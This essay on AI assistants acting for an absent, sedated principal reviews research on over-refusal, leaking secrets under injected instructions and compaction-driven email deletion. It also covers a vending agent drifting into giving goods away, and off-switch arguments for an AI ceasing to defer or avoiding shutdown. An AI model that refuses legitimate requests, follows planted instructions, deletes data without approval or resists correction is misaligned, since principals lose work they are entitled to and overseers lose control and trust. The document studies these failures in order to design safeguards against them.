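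Li and Shi's test, PrincipalBench, has 75 items and distinguishes six kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a fact the principal wanted withheld | Tells the buyer her minimum price |
| Capitulation | Gives up her stated position under pressure | Accepts a low offer because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | Weakens her position without revealing a specific fact | Hints that she is in a hurry |
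| Authoring | Puts the leak or concession into a document | Drafts an advertisement that includes her minimum |
| Moderation | Mishandles other people's confidences | Names the other witnesses to an incident |
| Sanity | Refuses the principal's own reasonable request | Won't summarise her notes for her |

The last category is there because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

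Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the items, with three sets of instructions and five repetitions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs, GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 53.6%, 71.1% and 75.3% respectively. These last three leaked something in only 3% of runs but failed to carry out a legitimate request in 67%, while the nine better models leaked in 12% and wrongly refused in 14%. The models that failed most often were therefore overcautious, and a model that fails much less often may still be more likely to reveal a secret.

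The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a prompt with seven rules, several of which would suit Ana's assistant. Under these rules, an agent should treat claims of urgency or authority as negotiating tactics. It should also say "I can't discuss that" rather than "I can't discuss her medical history", because the second reply reveals that there is a history to discuss. But the rules also made the agent suspicious of the principal herself, and it refused her requests in 9 of 12 test conversations. Labelling each message with its writer reduced that number to 3.

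The second remedy was to train small models to imitate a larger one that had the rules. Neither remedy produced a model that both leaked little and seldom refused without reason. Neither more training data nor reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, helped. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is structural, but this goes further than their evidence, because the models they trained were small and a better one might avoid it. They do point to a similar case at a much larger scale. Anthropic removed some training in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents from Claude Opus 4.8, which made the model more honest but easier to scam.

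Li works at Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells an agent that disputes bills by phone. The counterparties in the test were also language models, and a human negotiator may find weaknesses that the test did not expose.

When the principal is absent, an assistant dealing with a counterparty should lean towards refusing, because wrongly withholding information is easier to correct than wrongly disclosing it. Ana makes no requests while she is sedated, so her assistant can't wrongly refuse any of hers. It might withhold a letter that she allowed the board to see, but the board can ask Dilys for it. If it tells a buyer Ana's lowest price, no one can undo the disclosure.

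### The price of one sentence

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measures what such a leak costs. The paper describes SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the negotiation test mentioned earlier, which turns five duties from agency law into checks that a program can run on the log of a negotiation:

- *Loyalty*: never accept terms worse than the principal's limit.
- *Obedience*: stay within the authority she gave, and ask before exceeding it.
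- *Confidentiality*: don't reveal her limit, weaknesses or sensitive facts.
- *Candour*: don't misreport an offer to her.
- *Diligence*: pursue the available remedies, for example by escalating a complaint when a company stonewalls.

Of these duties, only the first three count towards faithful success, the measure defined earlier. The counterparty follows fixed rules, and if the agent discloses the principal's limit, it offers exactly that and won't move. Liu scores an agreement by its *surplus*,

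(*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*),

where *v* is what the agent obtained, *r* is the principal's limit and *v*\* is the best that a faithful agent could have obtained. Suppose the co-operative would accept £900,000 for its building and a good negotiator could get £1,000,000. A sale at £970,000 has a surplus of 0.7.

A simple program that shared useful evidence, kept secrets and asked before accepting doubtful offers averaged a surplus of 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else in the program's strategy, the surplus fell to zero. In the co-operative's case, that sentence would cost £70,000. This loss is a worst case, since Liu notes that today's AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they know.

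The simple program achieved faithful success in 92% of scenarios. Seventeen language models with downloadable weights ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of the agreements they reached involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. All but one of the models disclosed the person's limit more often than they broke it. One agent, disputing an internet bill, asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint if the two sides couldn't agree "at or above $145", and it got exactly $145. An assistant told never to go below a figure therefore also needs to be told not to mention it.

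Invented deadlines and made-up policies had almost no effect on how often the models breached a duty. Instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points. In one case, the agent supplied a customer's passport number and home address in response to a fake "automated compliance check". In some scenarios the principal tightened her limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met only the old limit. An assistant that misses a new instruction from a principal who is awake could also miss one from Dilys.

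Liu tested remedies on only one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Li and Shi's seven rules reduced the share of episodes in which it made agreements from 59% to 26%, but also lowered faithful success by seven points. A software block on unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all of them but did not reduce disclosures, because it did not check message content. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, and most models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so stronger models or higher reasoning settings would probably give better results. Even so, blocking Ana's assistant from signing anything would not stop it from telling the charity what she might accept.

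### When silence misleads

Refusing to speak is safer with a buyer than with Ana's own board. If members discuss the sale for an hour and the assistant never mentions her letter, they may conclude that she has no objection.

*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI delegate speaks at the right moments. The researchers replayed 137 recorded meetings in which four people designed a remote control, and treated one of them as absent. The delegate learned about that person from the first 60% of the meeting and represented them in the rest. The researchers found 1,126 moments when the real person had contributed an idea. The delegate got credit if it made the same point within a few turns, without inventing anything or repeating what others had already settled.

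A model working from the transcript alone stayed silent on 51.4% of these chances and earned credit on 26.1%. The team then had the model keep running notes on the state of the meeting, including the topic, the open questions, each person's position, the points already covered and whose turn it was. With the notes, it stayed silent on only 2.5% and earned credit on 52.2%. In one meeting, someone asked whether there were lights beneath the buttons. The model without notes said nothing, while the model with notes suggested putting them around or inside the buttons, which is what the absent designer had actually said next. In a smaller test, replacing the notes with a longer stretch of transcript lost most of the gain.

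The delegate became much more willing to speak, but not more accurate when it did. The first version took 48.6% of its chances to speak and the second took 97.5%, and each earned credit for about 54% of its attempts (26.1 / 48.6 and 52.2 / 97.5). Some of the uncredited attempts were true to the person but different from what they had said at that moment, and others made the right point without an important qualification. An extra suggestion does little harm in a design meeting, but at Ana's board, her tenants could lose their homes because of a point she never made.

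Ana's assistant could keep the same kind of notes but use them more narrowly. When the sale comes up and nobody has mentioned her letter, it should read out the relevant sentence with its date. When someone asks about a matter she never addressed, it should say that she has taken no position, so nobody mistakes its silence for her consent.

*I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues, 2025) studied how people treat a stand-in that follows roughly this rule. Fifteen pairs of people met in virtual reality to plan a weekend with a fictional friend, Lee, who had sent an animated stand-in. A hidden researcher operated the stand-in, which had prepared answers about the place, the activity and the food, and put off every other question by promising a later reply. Fourteen of the 15 pairs took Lee's preferences into account, and one participant gave up pizza for beef noodles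 after the stand-in pointed at the noodles.

The instructions had told the pairs to consider everyone's preferences, and no group worked from a written note, so the study can't show that a stand-in gets an absent person's views more consideration than a note would. It does show how a correction can come too late. Another 15 people watched the recordings from the stand-in's position, as if they were the absent friend, and could add comments. One said they were not good at swimming, but the group in the recording carried on planning a trip to the beach. These viewers had not written the stand-in's answers, which made disagreements likely. But Ana will face the same difficulty when she wakes, because by then the board may have based two weeks of decisions on something the assistant said on the first day.

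### Instructions that disappear

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the agent summarizes it, discards most of the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents do this, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

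In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as explaining that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction", though she also said she had not fully worked out what went wrong.

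An experiment makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar agent the same kind of inbox and the same instruction 100 times. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The summary kept Yue's condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the condition out (37%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 in 100 to 13, so losing the instruction was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

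Across a wider set of conversations, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such conditions on average. That average includes some crude methods, but even GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of them, depending on the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also found that summaries of real work sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

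This bias is bad for Ana because most of what protects her is a list of things not to do. A summary of her assistant's work would probably keep "help the board with the sale" and could easily lose "don't guess what I think about other buyers". In the experiments, the best remedy was a separate program that collected the standing instructions and attached them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Ana's rules are already in a signed document, so software can insert the whole text each time, without a model deciding which parts matter.

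### The assistant as its own source

A summary can also add things the user never said. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. The model had written that description, but after compaction it served as the user's instruction.

The same could happen to Ana's opinions. Suppose the assistant tells a board member that she would "probably" want guarantees for tenants. A week later, it searches for her views and finds that message in her sent mail, or a summary records it as "Ana wants guarantees". The assistant's next answer then appears to have evidence behind it, and the one after that appears to have two pieces of evidence. Repetition makes this worse. Wang and colleagues noticed that some conditions survived compaction because the agent had restated them while working, and a mistake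 that an agent keeps restating would presumably survive too.

This is why the record excludes anything the assistant wrote without Ana seeing it. To apply that rule, software has to mark the author of each message when the assistant sends it, because nobody can reliably tell Ana's writing from the assistant's later. The assistant should keep its own replies for Ana to review, but never search them for her views.

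### Adapting to the audience

Even an assistant that forgets nothing can change through contact with the same people. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents showing more than one. In 56 incidents, an AI had drifted over repeated use from its role or from what its user wanted. In 44, access or authority granted for one purpose had spread to others. The collection also includes Yue's failed attempt to stop an agent that had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails from her inbox by the time she reached the computer.

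The clearest case of drift involves a Claude agent that ran a small vending business in an office for three weeks, with the goal of making a profit. Customers kept talking it into discounts, then into free goods, and eventually it set prices to zero and bought a live fish. The business went broke, a failure that was visible in the accounts but not in any single conversation.

These counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents drift. Gradual drift is probably under-reported, because people notice it only when they compare the agent with what it was supposed to do. The vending business had a bank balance that could reveal drift. Ana's assistant talks to a few board members who thank it for clear answers and complain about vague ones, and they have no similar measure to show them when it starts telling them what they would like to hear.

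### Thirteen days over the sale

Suppose Ana recorded her answers in March, including the instruction not to guess about other buyers. She left her assistant free to discuss the sale with board members by email instead of giving it a closed list of permissions. The deputy chair wants the housing charity's offer to go through.

| Day | What happens | What the assistant writes | What slips | What would have held it |
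|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deputy asks where Ana stands | "On 8 March Ana said: 'Not to a developer. Anyone else, I don't know yet.'" | Nothing | |
| 2 | He replies that the charity will let tenants stay, so her worry no longer applies | "Yes, that meets her main concern." | She gave one reason and never called it her main one. The assistant has also decided that the offer satisfies her. | "Her reason was that people would lose their homes. She added that she hadn't thought about other buyers." |
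| 5 | He says the charity wants an answer by Friday and everyone else has agreed | "I'm sure Ana wouldn't want to hold things up." | The assistant makes her sound flexible, with nothing in the record to support it. | "Ana can't answer by Friday, and she asked her assistant not to guess." |
| 12 | The history is full and the assistant summarises it for its own use | "Ana backs the charity if tenants can stay. Help the board finalise." | The instruction not to guess has gone, and the assistant's remarks have become Ana's view. | Software that inserts the March entry and her rules, word for word, after every summary |
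| 13 | The secretary asks for a line for the minutes | "Ana supports the sale to the charity, provided tenants can stay." | A false statement enters a permanent document. | The quotation from day 1 |

The deputy may not have lied at any point. The charity's promise, the deadline and the other members' agreement could all be real, so a filter that looks for deception would find nothing. Comparing each reply with the one before wouldn't help much either, because the line in the minutes follows naturally from the summary and is obviously wrong only when compared with the March entry.

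Software could avoid most of this by starting a fresh session for each question, containing only Ana's record, her rules and the new message. On day 13 the session would then include none of the assistant's earlier concessions and little except Ana's own words. It would also be short, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments some compaction methods kept about 90% of conditions in short histories but far fewer in long ones.

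In a fresh session, the assistant won't notice that the deputy has now asked the same question three times in different forms. Software can count his messages and alert Dilys, who could ask him to stop. If the replies from days 2 and 5 have already gone out, the assistant also needs to tell him that neither was Ana's view, since he has probably repeated them to the rest of the board.

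## Measuring drift and setting a limit on it

Anyone could see that the line in the minutes was false, because Ana had answered the question in March, but most questions have no recorded answer. Earp and colleagues, who want to build a personalised predictor of patients' wishes, concede that it may be impossible to show that any prediction about an incapacitated patient was right. The patient may have left no record of what she wanted, and nobody can ask her now, or later if doctors withhold treatment and she dies. If she recovers, she may give a different answer than she would have before she fell ill, and some illnesses change people so much that it's unclear whether the same person is answering.

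A husband's guess has the same problem, so switching methods doesn't solve it. Earp and colleagues recommend comparing methods on people who can still answer, as the studies of relatives' predictions did. Researchers can also study people who are close to losing capacity, predict their answers from earlier data, and compare the predictions with what they say shortly before the loss and after recovery. These studies show how well a method works on average, but Ana can find out how well it works on her by taking the test herself while she is well.

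### A test before the absence

Ana and her assistant answer the same questions, and neither sees the other's answers:

1. Dilys collects questions that people are likely to ask, for example from Ana's doctor and her family.
2. Ana answers them in private, and Dilys keeps the answers where the assistant can't search them.
3. The assistant answers from the record as if Ana were away. It may abstain.
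4. Ana reads what the assistant wrote, learns who would receive it, and says whether she would stand by it.

The last step is needed because a statement can match Ana's opinion and still be something she would never send to her brother. It comes last because people tend to go along with a model's answer once they have seen it. The assistant's answer counts as an error if it conflicts with hers or if she wouldn't stand by it.

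The score means little without a baseline. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models, all now old, on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models did better than a sensible baseline, which assumed that left-wing volunteers always choose the left-wing candidate's policy and right-wing volunteers the other's. For Ana, the baseline might be the answer most patients give.

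### Words, positions or outcomes

Two people rarely phrase an answer identically, so the tester has to decide what counts as a match. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define three kinds of equivalence between a person and a model that takes her place in a group decision. A *clone* is as likely as she is to say any given thing in any given situation. A looser standard requires each of the model's contributions to affect the discussion as hers would have. The loosest requires only that the final outcome be worth as much, on average, as it would have been with her there.

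Jarrett and colleagues argue that cloning is both too strong and too weak as a test. It is too strong because it penalises differences of style that affect nothing. It is too weak because a small mismatch in one reply changes what the others say next, and the mismatches can compound. They prefer to compare outcomes, and measure the gap as

max over *τ* and *Q* of *L*(E[*Q*(outcome with her)], E[*Q*(outcome with the model)]).

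Here *τ* is the procedure that turns people's contributions into a decision, *Q* is a way of valuing the result, E is an average over everything that might happen, and *L* is the size of the difference. This quantity is called "representativity", although zero is the best score.

Taking the maximum over procedures matters because one procedure can hide differences between models that another reveals. Jarrett and colleagues tested trained and untrained models on data from groups of three to five people in Britain. Each person had criticised a draft statement, which another AI then revised. When a model replaced one person's criticism, a judging AI found the revised statements about equally close to the original, whichever model wrote the criticism. The researchers think this is because the revising AI tends to ignore outliers. Replacing everyone's criticism made the weaker models much easier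 to identify.

Ana's board could hide a bad representative in the same way. If the other members would approve the sale anyway, an assistant that reversed her opinion would not change the outcome and would still get a perfect score. The tester should therefore also imagine a procedure in which Ana has the deciding vote.

For most of her questions, comparing positions is enough, including any conditions and how strongly she holds them. "Yes, for six weeks" and "Six weeks would be fine" match, but "yes" alone matches neither. Ana's own verdict in the last step has to settle doubtful cases. Jarrett and colleagues used a model to estimate how far participants would agree with each outcome, but they accept that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling a representative good.

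### How consistent Ana is

Ana won't always answer the same question the same way, so nobody should expect the assistant to match her every time. Dilys can ask her some of the questions again two weeks later to see how often her answers change.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, as described earlier, can make the model look more accurate than it is. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since rerun their well-known experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Given a two-hour interview with a person and that person's other survey answers, the model chose the same answer as the person on 72.8% of questions from a large American survey. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing 72.8% by 79.5% gives about 92%, which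 sounds close to perfect.

But always giving the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and dividing that by 79.5% gives 75%. A rule that ignores the person altogether is already three-quarters of the way to a perfect score. It is fairer to start counting at the baseline:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%.

The model gets about two-thirds of the way from guessing with no information about a person to matching their answers as well as they match their own. This is a good result, much better than that of the digital twins described earlier, but it comes from ordinary survey questions, not choices about dialysis.

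In other data, dividing the twins' accuracy by the participants' own consistency hides the twins' failure to beat a simple average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) re-examined twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins reached 89.0% of the participants' own consistency, while giving everyone the average answer to each question reached 92.6%.

Ahn and colleagues also tested whether the twins failed only because people answer inconsistently. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then used repeated answers to separate the part of the difference that lasted from the part that didn't. About 61% of the variation lasted. Most of that was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's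 own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%. So most of what the model missed was people's lasting opinions, and the best way to learn Ana's opinion is still to ask her the exact question.

Dividing by consistency has another flaw, which is that consistency isn't really a ceiling. Suppose Ana would accept some treatment on 80% of occasions. Two of her answers agree with a probability of

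0.8² + 0.2² = 68%,

but an assistant that always says "yes" matches her 80% of the time. The ratio is 118%, so it would seem to represent Ana better than she represents herself. The tester should report the assistant's accuracy, the baseline and her consistency as three separate numbers.

### What sixty right answers prove

If the assistant's true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance that it answers 60 test questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so if the assistant gets all 60 right, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than about 5%. When there are no errors, three divided by the number of questions gives roughly the same limit. A single error in the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%, and bringing it below 1% would take 299 right answers in a row.

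No current model is likely to get all 60 questions right if it has to answer every one. At the accuracy that Park and colleagues measured, the chance is less than one in a hundred million. The assistant can only succeed if it abstains when it is unsure. If it answers 40% of the questions, Ana has to go through 150 of them to get 60 answers to check. She also has to set the rule for abstaining before anyone sees the results. Otherwise someone could make the rule stricter until the errors disappeared, which would make the limit invalid.

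Even a low error rate adds up over a long absence. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, 40 statements contain 0.8 errors on average. The chance that at least one is wrong can't be higher than that average, so it is at most 80%. If the errors are independent, it is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

The chance of at least one error could be as low as 2%, if one misreading of Ana would make all 40 statements wrong together. That figure shouldn't reassure her, because if the misreading happened, the board would hear the same mistake 40 times. The 80% limit is the safest to plan with because it holds however the errors are related.

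These figures assume an error rate of 2%, which the test can't confirm. Sixty right answers don't rule out a rate of 4.9%, and at that rate the chance of at least one error in 40 independent statements is 86%.

The test also relies on the questions people ask while Ana is away resembling the ones she was asked in March. They probably won't, because people write to her assistant about whatever her papers don't already settle. Suppose the assistant never errs on easy questions and errs on 20% of hard ones. If ten of the 60 test questions are hard, its average error rate on the test is 3.3%, and it has an 11% chance of a perfect score. If 80% of the questions people ask while Ana is away are hard, its average error rate on those questions is 16%.

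Ahn and colleagues found a steep fall of this sort. They tested a model that other researchers had trained on answers from 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies outside its training data. A similar model without the training explained about 1.8% in the new studies. The tester should therefore choose awkward questions and report the results for each subject separately. If only 15 of the 60 answers concern medical treatment, the limit for treatment is 18%, even if all 15 are right.

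### When to abstain

Let *g* be the benefit of a correct statement and *h* the harm of a wrong one, both compared with saying nothing. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, speaking is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h* on average. This is more than zero only if

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

The earlier rule about stopping treatment has the same form. If the harm is 49 times the benefit, the assistant should be more than 98% sure.

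Sixty right answers support a confidence of about 95%, so they can justify an inference only if the harm of a mistake is less than about 19 times the benefit of being right. The harm of wrongly telling a doctor that Ana would refuse life-saving treatment surely exceeds that limit, however high the model's stated confidence.

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the general rule for programs that classify things, which is to answer when the expected error is below some cut-off and otherwise abstain. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the rule still holds when nobody can put a number on how bad a mistake is. Ana might instead say "answer as much as you can, as long as no more than 2% of your answers are wrong", or "answer at least half, and keep errors as low as possible", and the same rule would be the best policy for either instruction.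 The cut-off still has to come from test data, but the assistant doesn't need exact probabilities to choose which questions to answer. It only needs a score that ranks its answers correctly from safest to riskiest.

Writing the rule into the assistant's instructions may not work. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to answer quiz questions only if they were sure enough. At a required confidence of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, the required confidence made almost no difference to whether they gave it.

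Larger models are better at this but still not good. Moon notes that in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four would have scored higher by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a mid-sized model, Gemma 27B, used its own confidence when deciding whether to answer, but gave it too little weight relative to the threshold in its instructions. An assistant that often says "I don't know" may therefore just be following the wording of its prompt.

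It is better to have separate software apply the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes three operations: finding a score that separates good answers from bad ones, turning that score into a probability (*calibration*), and applying a threshold. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. In Moon's experiment, software that applied a threshold to calibrated scores beat the "I abstain" line at a 50% threshold when the scores were calibrated on the same questions. When they were calibrated on a different quiz, the software did worse than the line at a 75% threshold. If Ana's assistant is calibrated on questions about her travel plans, its confidence about dialysis may be meaningless.

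A model may also be calibrated without any information about Ana. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a model that had only demographic facts gave very well-calibrated probabilities, but they were just 3% better than using the overall split of answers as the forecast, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100%. With interviews and survey answers, the improvement was 28%. The 85% estimate for a few weeks of dialysis could be perfectly calibrated even though it needed no information about Ana.

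### Drift that builds on itself

The calculations so far treat statements as separate, but in the thirteen-day exchange each reply started from the one before. We can measure drift on a scale from 0, where Ana would fully endorse the statement, to 1, where it is the opposite of her view. If each statement builds on the last and adds an error of at most *b*, drift after *n* statements can reach *bn*.

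Now suppose the assistant goes back to the record before each statement and removes a fraction *k* of the drift so far. Then

new drift = (1 − *k*) × old drift + *b*,

and starting from zero, drift after *n* statements is at most

(*b* / *k*)(1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ).

The drift never exceeds *b*/*k*. At that level, going back to the record removes exactly as much drift as the next statement adds. With *b* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.25, the limit is 0.08.

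| Statements | Drift if each builds on the last | Drift if each also removes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

After 40 statements, the uncorrected assistant could be most of the way to the opposite of Ana's opinion, although no single reply moved it far. (The 0.80 here is a distance, unlike the 80% in the earlier calculation, which was a probability.) If every question starts a fresh session, no earlier drift carries over, so *k* is 1 and the limit is 0.02.

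Nobody has measured *b* or *k* for a real assistant, so these values are only illustrations. The useful result is that regular correction limits how far drift can go, while smaller errors alone don't. Without correction, halving *b* doubles the number of statements drift takes to reach the same level.

The ceiling depends on the record being right and the assistant reading it correctly. If the assistant takes Ana's "I couldn't live like that" as a refusal of all dialysis, it repeats the mistake each time it returns to the email. When the misreading is a distance *m* from her real view, drift can reach *m* + *b*/*k*. If *m* is 0.3, that is 0.38, and starting a fresh session doesn't reduce the 0.3 that comes from the misreading.

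Ana's views may also have changed since she wrote or said what is in the record, perhaps because of her illness. If they moved by *c* between March and the day of her sedation, the limit becomes *c* + *m* + *b*/*k*. The assistant can't reduce *c*. It can only give the date of what it quotes and mention what has happened since.

### Why a machine would wait for an answer

Some AI researchers hope that a machine that is unsure what people want will choose to let them correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard argument. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

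Suppose Ana is well and her assistant is considering a reply to the board. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the reply is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it costs her 20. Sending it is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average, and saying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks Ana and she knows her own mind, she approves the reply when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never the worse choice if the human decides rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad.

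When Ana is sedated, her phone can't approve good replies and stop bad ones for her. At most, a time limit expires and the software treats her silence as a yes or a no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider this case, replacing the human's choice with a random event unrelated to whether the plan is good. If silence counts as a yes with probability *r*, asking is worth *r* × 1, which is never more than the 1 from sending the reply without asking. An assistant that consulted Ana for six years because she could approve good replies and stop bad ones would now have no reason to ask. It would send the reply because it estimates the reply's value at slightly above zero. The abstention rule gives the same result, since the threshold is 20/30, or 67%, and the assistant is 70% sure.

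So the argument for deference no longer applies when the principal is absent, which is also when nobody can catch a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car should not give an off switch to a toddler who is its only passenger.

Waiting for Ana becomes worthwhile again if she is likely to wake in three weeks and would lose less than 6 from the delay. Otherwise the assistant could ask somebody else, but the game only partly supports that. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with information the human lacks may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Ana's assistant has read six years of her email and Dilys hasn't, so by this logic it might conclude that consulting Dilys would only make its decision worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that when the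 human makes mistakes, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. So the assistant has less reason to listen to Dilys as it becomes more confident about what Ana wants.

Today's language models don't decide by calculating expected values in this way, so the game doesn't predict what Ana's assistant will do. But it shows that uncertainty alone is a poor safeguard for someone who can't answer. Ana's limits have to be in software that the assistant can't override. The values of *g* and *h* should come from her, because an assistant that estimates the harm of its own mistakes can find a way to justify speaking.

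### Checks that work without her

A second AI representative could answer each question separately, and the two could give an answer only when they agree. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only 1.2% of the time. But suppose a misleading letter leads both to the same wrong answer on 5% of questions, and each makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to bring its total error rate to 10%. Then an answer they agree on is wrong about 6% of the time, so requiring agreement helps much less.

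Running the same model twice is almost useless as a check. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the model repeated about 95% of its survey answers when run again, while the people repeated only 80% of theirs. The model was more consistent than the people it was imitating, even when it was wrong about them. A second representative should come from another developer and read different evidence, such as Ana's messages to her family instead of her letters to the board. Dividing the evidence this way would leave each representative with less of it. The two models may also share a general idea of what people want, so their agreement should count for little if a model with no information about Ana gives the same answer.

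Somebody who knows Ana has evidence that isn't in any mailbox. Relatives predict patients' wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time, but even a weak source is useful if its mistakes differ from the assistant's. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, Ana's sister is right 68% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that the assistant is wrong falls from 10% to 5%. When they disagree, it rises to 19%, which is reason enough to abstain if the statement is important. Her sister has to answer before she sees the assistant's draft, because otherwise her agreement isn't independent evidence.

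Dilys can also audit what the assistant has already sent by comparing each statement with its source. This finds statements that depart from the record, but not those that follow a misleading record. Checking only a sample is risky when there are few statements. If four of 40 are wrong and she checks ten at random, she has a 70% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, she has a 25% chance of finding it. Forty short messages take less than an hour to read, so she should read them all. She should also read anything that isn't a plain quotation before it goes out, because the board could act on a mistake before an end-of-week audit finds it.

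Dilys can also measure drift directly with the pre-absence test, by holding back 20 of the questions Ana answered and putting one to the assistant each day through the same channel the board uses. If its answers stop matching Ana's, something about the assistant has changed, such as its summary of the conversation or the model behind it. This check only detects large changes, because 20 right answers are still compatible with an error rate of 14%. It also can't detect changes in Ana.

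### A budget for three weeks

Suppose Ana had decided in March that she would accept a 15% chance of her assistant misrepresenting her at least once while she was away. That chance is at most the sum of the risks of each statement, however the errors are related, so she can divide the 15% among the statements her assistant makes.

The terms she signed let the assistant send the board only whole documents and a few fixed replies, so its reports and inferences are for her doctor and her sister. She therefore asked test questions only about treatment and daily care, and the assistant answered 60 without a mistake.

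| Kind of statement | Most it may send | Assumed error rate | Risk used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole letter or entry with its date, inserted by software | 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| A report of a view she stated, which a second person checks against the source | 3 | 1% | 3% |
| An inference labelled as one | 2 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| A new position or a commitment | 0 | | 0 |
| "Ana's assistant doesn't know" | No limit | | 0 |

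The total is 14.7%. Only the 4.9% rate comes from a test; the other two are guesses. Ana would need about 3,000 faultless quotations to prove that the rate for quotations is as low as 0.1%. Replies of "I don't know" add nothing to the total because they don't describe her views, but a doctor who gets only those replies gets no help from her.

Two inferences use up about two-thirds of the allowance, so the easiest way to make the assistant safer is to allow no inferences. Ana might still allow them for questions where a mistake is easy to correct, such as whether she would want visitors or the radio on.

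The assistant should stop making inferences if it fails one of the daily questions, if the company replaces the model, or if Ana's condition changes in a way she didn't consider in March. If the three weeks turn into six, the assistant does not get a new risk budget, because Ana accepted a 15% risk for the whole absence and nobody can ask her to accept more while she is sedated.

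## When the person returns, and when they never do

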